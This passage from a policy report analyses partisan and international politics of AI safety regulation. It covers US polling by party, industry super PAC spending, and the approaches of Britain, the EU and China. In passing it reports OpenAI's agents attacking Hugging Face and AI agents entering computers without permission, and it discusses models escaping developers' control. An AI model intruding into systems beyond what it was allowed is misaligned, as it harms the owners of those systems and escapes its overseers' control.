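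Democrats and Republicans differ only modestly in their fear of an AI catastrophe. In a 2025 poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The gap on strict government regulation was 12 points, and party had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for traits such as age, education and ideology. This last result is hard to interpret because ideology and party overlap so much that controlling for one removes much of the other. Politico's 11-point gap in 2026 is a little larger than the 7-point gap on humanity's future in 2025, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

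Opinions about the government's ability to regulate AI have changed more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful of it than Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Pew had already found a year earlier that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Overall confidence hardly moved, going from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026 in Fox News polls, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many people seem to have been judging the president rather than the agencies.

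The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said it was. When Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, the figures were 80% and 58%. The share had risen in both parties, and the gap between them went from 24 points to 22.

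Both of these surveys came before September. The nearest comparison for the period since then is between two different pollsters. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in late September, and most of the difference between the two polls is among Republicans, as one would expect if they had taken their cue from Trump. But YouGov recruits volunteers online, while AP-NORC draws its panel at random, and the wording was not identical. The gap has probably grown since the summer, but the size of the increase is unclear.

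The alarm in September did not obviously raise the overall share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September, although 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure".

The table orders recent poll questions by the size of the gap. It includes figures from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, and from the AI Policy Institute's June poll, as reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

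| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build more powerful AI until it is controllable (Tech.co) | June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Congress should address loss of control (Tech.co) | June 2026 | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
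| Pause AI development (The Blaze) | September 2026 | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government does too little (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

Questions about aims mostly produce small gaps, while questions about stopping development or about the government's performance produce larger ones. The first row shows the risk of reading too much into any single result. Taken literally, it means that 83% of Republicans support something close to a halt, since no developer can yet show that a much more capable system would be controllable. But far fewer Trump voters supported a pause three months later. People are less likely to agree that a dangerous product should be safe first when they hear what this would involve.

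### How party cues work

Few voters have time to study an AI bill. Many rely on party cues instead, and support a bill if their own leaders back it. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) describes the long-standing theory that voters use these cues as "heuristics", or rules of thumb. If so, the influence of cues should depend on how much people know about a policy and how hard they tend to think. Earlier tests of this had mixed results. AI safety law is new and technical, so under this theory party cues about it should be powerful.

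Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies what voters are told about each party's position on an AI safety law and measures their support for it. Experiments on other subjects give some idea of what would happen. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a free trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' positions on it in two surveys. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. These respondents were also more likely to look for more information, so people do not always stop thinking about a policy once they know where the parties stand.

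Vaccines are a closer comparison in one respect, because they involve a scientific dispute about danger. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which correcting false claims reduced people's fear of vaccines only when the correction came from someone in their own party. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. By analogy, a Republican voter might discount a warning about losing control of AI from Bernie Sanders but listen to the same warning from Josh Hawley.

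The closest experiment on AI itself tested trust in a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation then shifted their beliefs 28% less than it did in a neutral control group, so a shift that would normally be 10 points on a scale would be about 7. The result has some bearing on elections, since Labow reports that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. The experiment did not measure how a party's position affects support for regulation.

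A poll on preempting state AI laws comes closer to this, but it was not an experiment. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked voters in December 2025 about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. Democrats opposed it by 57% to 30%, and Republicans by 47% to 41%. The pollsters then told the Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill and asked what Democratic leaders should do. About 70% said to oppose it and 15% to support it. Trump's name probably explains part of the 13-point rise in opposition. But the second question was about leaders rather than the bill, and everyone had just answered other questions about preemption, so the rise does not measure the effect of telling Democrats who backed the bill.

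A registered trial called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from 21 August to 1 November 2026, may soon provide better evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organizations that deal with AI's effects. The trial tests whether identity changes which harms people care about, but it does not test what party leaders can do.

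Trump's own influence on the issue looked weak in mid-September. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with 42% unsure and 18% disapproving. More Republicans thought he put innovation first than thought he put safety first, although they themselves chose safety by 73% to 18%. A clear cue from Trump would be most likely to move the unsure Republicans. They had not yet received one, because he mocked the danger on 14 September and then signed an accord against it on 29 September.

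Republican voters also hear from other conservatives. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with messages about AI from Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one from the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three messages said different things, so the comparison doesn't show whether voters were responding to the speaker or the argument. The institute has an interest in the result because it has opposed preemption, but as a conservative group it also has some credibility with Republicans.

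### Electricity, jobs and loss of control

In the midterms, voters talked about AI largely in terms of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in the network's exit polls. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. In each of the states CBS examined, most voters in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns.

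This does not mean that AI decided the election. A voter can call many things a major factor, and the economy, democracy, corruption and the cost of living ranked higher in the exit poll by CBS News (2026). Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway, and Republicans who disliked data centers mostly voted Republican.

Voters who opposed local data centers were not necessarily thinking about loss of control. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In CBS's earlier polling, doubts about local data centers came from their perceived effects on the environment and resources. But concerns about data centers and about AI itself do overlap. The exit poll found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while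 those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Congress could make data centers pay for their own power lines, which would satisfy many of these voters but leave developers free to train any model they liked. When a town votes against a data center, it usually gets built somewhere else. Such refusals would slow the approach to AGI only if they became so common that developers ran short of computing power, and they would slow careful and careless developers alike.

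Party also affects practical worries, perhaps more than it affects fear of catastrophe. In February and March, Annenberg's first survey found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. By November, most Republican voters told CBS they were opposed. Republican opposition may have grown over the summer, but part of the difference may be because Annenberg let people answer "neither", which about a third of Republicans did. In the same Annenberg survey, 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Some of this gap must come from age, since more of the Republicans were not working.

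Faked political content worries Republicans at least as much as Democrats. Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the election, and more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about such content (WSHU, *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content*, 2026). A politician who wants support from both parties for AI rules would find it easier to start with faked content than with data centers, but rules on faked content would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

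General support for AI regulation has also been a poor guide to election results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In the AI Policy Institute's poll before the 2024 election, 76% had favoured candidates who advocated regulation, but Trump then won on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Voters evidently liked such candidates if all else was equal, but candidates usually differ in other ways too.

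### Money on both sides

The AI industry tried to make politicians afraid to oppose it. In August 2025 some of its richest figures started Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each that year.

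The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections. The network has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. A Republican strategist and a former Democratic aide run it together. This arrangement lets the industry keep allies in Congress whichever party wins. It also gives the industry a reason to prevent AI from becoming a partisan issue, because a party that adopted regulation as its cause would be expensive to win back.

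Supporters of stronger rules organized in much the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (unconnected with Politico's pollster), an American group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. HR NEWS notes that this side has its own problems with transparency. Both campaigns therefore put money from AI companies or their leaders into each party, so a voter would have had trouble telling which party the industry supported.

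The Intercept analyzed federal records and reported on 29 October that the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. If nearly all the rest went to primaries, that 5% is about $3 million, which is very little for a national campaign. The Intercept attributes this to the industry retreating once it saw how unpopular data centers and AI had become.

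Another explanation for the early spending gives less weight to voters' opinions of AI. Few people vote in primaries, so money goes further there, and in most districts the winner of one party's primary is almost certain to win the seat. A network that wants grateful members in both parties would spend early even if the public loved AI. The industry has had little electoral success, though it helped defeat at least one of its targets. Its money may have mainly affected members who took care to avoid being attacked and never were, an effect that spending totals can't measure.

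### Whether AI will divide the parties as climate did

Some partisan division over AI has already begun. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argued in March that Trump had clarified where the two sides stood when his order against state AI laws favored industry lobbyists over consumers and the states. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and her colleagues sorted about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada into four groups by how they expected AI to affect prices, products and jobs. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs about AI already followed party lines, and Borwein and her colleagues think politicians could easily exploit the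 split. But they asked about the economy, where the parties have disagreed about regulation for generations, and not about whether AI might escape control.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a new subject becomes partisan. The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four cases of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI was then so new that neither party was identified with it, and sponsors could present a bill as being about insurance or hiring, for example, and avoid subjects the parties already fought over. Agreement became harder as AI was tied to those subjects, lobbying became better organized, and stronger measures replaced mild ones. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied to the survey. The four cases were all laws that passed, so they may overstate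 how much the parties agreed in the early years.

Their argument fits what has happened since. Data centers have tied AI to energy and the environment, which Democrats and Republicans have fought over for decades. Proposals have grown from study groups to a new federal department with the power to stop research. In climate politics, agreement collapsed at a similar point, when leaders had to vote on costly limits. If Trump vetoed a Democratic AI bill in 2027, that would do more to divide voters along party lines than anything in 2026, because each party would then have an official position on the same bill.

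One reason to expect AI to keep dividing both parties is that its gains and losses don't follow party lines. Coal and oil companies were concentrated in states that became Republican, whereas most leading AI developers are in California, where Democrats have as much reason as anyone to protect them. Workers who fear for their jobs and people who live near planned data centers vote for both parties. Republican voters also hear conflicting advice from their own politicians, since Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have opposed parts of Trump's policy. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Harris voters, but still doubtful about letting the industry develop it without government safeguards. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that more Republicans want stricter rules than oppose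 them, even when the alternative is losing ground to China.

AI also differs from climate change in that it can cause distinct incidents, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network. A serious AI accident would have a date and victims, while warming shows up in averages that people can dispute. That difference could keep the parties in agreement on AI for a while. But COVID-19 had dates and victims too, and Americans soon divided by party over masks and vaccines.

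Voters in both parties will most likely keep agreeing that AI must stay under human control but come to disagree about pauses, new agencies and data centers. Rules on testing, incident reporting and shutdown could still pass if leaders of both parties publicly endorsed them before either party claimed them as its own. A long halt would be much harder to pass. If the AP-NORC question is repeated in 2027, a fall in Republican concern to well below half, with Democratic concern unchanged, would be an early sign that AI is dividing the parties as climate change has.

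## Parties and governments outside the United States

The effect of party is hard to separate from personality and timing with only two American presidents to compare, so evidence from other countries helps. Britain has had both Conservative and Labour governments since ChatGPT appeared, and the European Union has changed its policy under the same Commission president. China has no party competition.

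### Britain under the Conservatives and Labour

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test such models. He thought it was too early for new laws, and the institute still had no legal powers two years later, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

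Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. In its first official list of planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Twenty months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, a delay criticised in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

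Labour has enough seats to pass almost any bill, so a filibuster or veto does not explain the delay to its AI bill. LabourList's essay, which supports a ban on superintelligence, attributes the delay to competing priorities. Ministers also reportedly held the bill back in early 2025 to avoid a disagreement with the new Trump administration.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, where it could improve itself without human direction. AISI's directors had briefed him in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant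 limitations". They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. One of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so Conservative and Labour prime ministers have listened to some of the same people.

Burnham's response was mostly diplomatic. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announces a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, but it does not mention a frontier AI bill. The G20 summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

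The UK government has a cybersecurity bill before Parliament that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the plans put no obligation on AI developers. Any duty to report AI incidents might apply only to the victims.

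In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses and several parties, called for an AI bill. The same month Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the authorities. Unlike the American bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, it does not require measuring AI against human abilities, but officials would still have to predict whether a model could overcome or evade them. Individual members' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to go much further without government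 support. The government had also recently rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

The other parties do not divide neatly either. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach. The Conservative manifesto emphasized investment, but Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. Reform UK, a right-wing party, made no comparable proposal. British politicians seem to favor binding rules more when they are not in government. Labour wanted such rules in opposition, and its backbenchers still do.

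### The European Union's law and its delay

The EU has stronger legal powers over AI developers than any other democratic government. The European Parliament passed its AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act's main supporters were the centre-right European People's Party, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, the liberals of Renew Europe and the Greens. Together these groups had about 490 seats, so more than 30 votes must have come from members further to the right or left, or without a group.

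The most serious resistance to the EU's AI Act came from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead. Party cannot explain their agreement, because Emmanuel Macron's centrists governed France, a coalition led by Social Democrats governed Germany, and Giorgia Meloni's nationalists led the Italian government. But France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. All three governments eventually accepted the law.

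The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest apply to models presumed to pose a "systemic risk", including any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar would pause training above the same 10^25 threshold.

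Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million under the Illinois law. But the Act mostly exempts research before a model goes on the market. If a developer built an automated AI researcher and used it only in its own laboratory in California, the Commission might have no power over it.

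In 2026 the EU loosened another part of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 or August 2028. The law also banned AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The duties on the most powerful models stayed in place.

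Changed circumstances explain the delay better than party does. Between 2021, when the Commission proposed the original law, and 2025, when it proposed the delay, European leaders became more worried about falling behind the United States and China, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Ursula von der Leyen of the European People's Party was the Commission's president both times. The 2024 European elections moved Parliament to the right, but in March 2026 Parliament approved its negotiating position on the delay by more than ten to one, a margin too wide for either of the two largest groups to have voted against it.

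### China without party competition

For several years, Chinese leaders have mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2023 China published an AI governance initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency systems. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

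China's binding rules have focused more on what chatbots tell the public. The government published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. As in the EU, research on models that the public cannot use is largely exempt.

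China can act quickly. In August 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week, and the rule took effect two days after officials announced it. It could probably stop a domestic AI project just as quickly, since no opposition party or independent court could delay it. But the government can only respond to problems it knows about. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about a new illness, and the city did not lock down until 23 January. An engineer who saw an AI model escape its controls might fear similar punishment for reporting it.

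The absence of rival parties does not make China eager to slow down either. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Chinese experts rejected recent appeals by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. These advisers do not set policy, but their position is close to that of the Trump officials who oppose a slowdown and are considering mandatory reporting.

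### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Biden's officials had already discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the new talks.

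During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to be useful, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. One likely case is an AI agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission, much as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. The United States still has no general federal requirement for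 companies to report incidents, so it could warn China only about those it happened to learn of.

Chinese negotiators seem to want more detailed commitments. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round to discuss how to grade risks, how quickly governments must report a loss of control, and what should happen if they don't. It also wanted more countries to take part. Bessent's stated aims, reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, included sharing good testing practices and preventing misunderstandings.

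The next round was set for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear from public accounts whether that meeting took place on time or what it produced. The clearest result so far came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen eight days earlier. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

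This agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It adds that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. Trump's version is broader, but presidents from both US parties have now made Xi a similar promise.

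Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AI will compete with tariffs and chips for their attention. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### The briefing of the UN Security Council

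The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September and warned that AI could put everyone at risk. The Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China are among the five members that can veto its decisions. Britain initiated the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where an Anthropic co-founder also spoke.

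The company leaders drew more attention to the warning but did not change the votes, so for now the Council is more useful for publicizing the danger than for controlling it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. VOA reports that Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China prefers to work through the UN, where it has many allies, but has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories.

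### Why a government might not slow down alone

An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry can discourage a government from slowing down alone. Suppose each of two countries would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and the probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if one slows down and 3% if both do. Suppose also that a country loses 5 points by falling behind and gains 4 by getting ahead. The table gives the average result for the first country.

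| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The first country slows down | −3 | −8 − 5 = −13 |
| The first country races | −8 + 4 = −4 | −10 |

The first country does better by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is racing or slowing down, so it has to guess what the rival will do. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, the average result for the first country is −13 + 10*q* if it slows down and −10 + 6*q* if it races. Slowing down is better only if *q* is above 75%.

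Verification can make a government more confident that its rival has slowed down. In this example, a government that is 50% sure of this should race, but one that is 90% sure should not. The party in office affects the calculation only if it changes the numbers, though a leader's view of the danger could change them a great deal. If all three probabilities of catastrophe were a tenth as large, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and even perfect inspections would not help. A president who sincerely believes the danger is a hoax therefore has little use for verification, while one who fears it has a strong reason to negotiate.

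Inspectors would probably start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than software. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centers and check records of how companies used them. These checks would become less reliable as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Each country would also worry that inspectors might steal its secrets.

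The Shenzhen promise would be harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. An army could remove human control from a weapon in minutes by changing its software, without any visible change to the weapon.

Rivalry between countries is a good explanation for why governments avoid a long pause. It is a much weaker explanation for why Britain doesn't require developers to report incidents. Reporting would be a small burden for developers, and the EU required it while competing with the same countries.

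### Country, party or industry

| Government | Party in power | Leading developers based there | Binding national or EU rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022–2024 | Conservative | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | None |
| Britain, since July 2024 | Labour | Google DeepMind | None |
| European Union | Centrist majority, with support from other groups | Few, such as Mistral | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
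| China | Communist Party | Several | Registration of public services; rules on content |
| United States, 2021–2025 | Democratic president | Most | Reporting duty from October 2023 |
| United States, since January 2025 | Republican president | Most | None specific to frontier models |

Country explains these differences best. Britain and the EU both have few leading developers, but only the EU has a binding law on frontier models. Companies will accept a good deal of regulation to keep selling to the EU's 450 million people. Britain has about 70 million people and relies on agreements with American developers for AISI to test their models early. Even without such a law, Britain spends far more on testing models than the United States does. China and the United States both have leading developers, but their political systems produce very different rules.

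The presence of developers comes second. It helps explain why France and Germany tried to weaken the AI Act and why California's governor rejected his state's strictest AI bill. But having an industry to protect does not always prevent binding rules, since China regulates companies it badly wants to succeed.

Party explains the least about AI policy outside the United States. In Britain, the change from a Conservative to a Labour government led to a promise of binding rules, but none have been passed. European parties from the left and right voted together both to pass the AI Act and to delay parts of it. The clearest effect of party in any country is Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting requirement. This conclusion could change if a Labour government passed its bill or a Democratic president took office, since there are so few governments to compare and most leading developers are in just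 two countries.
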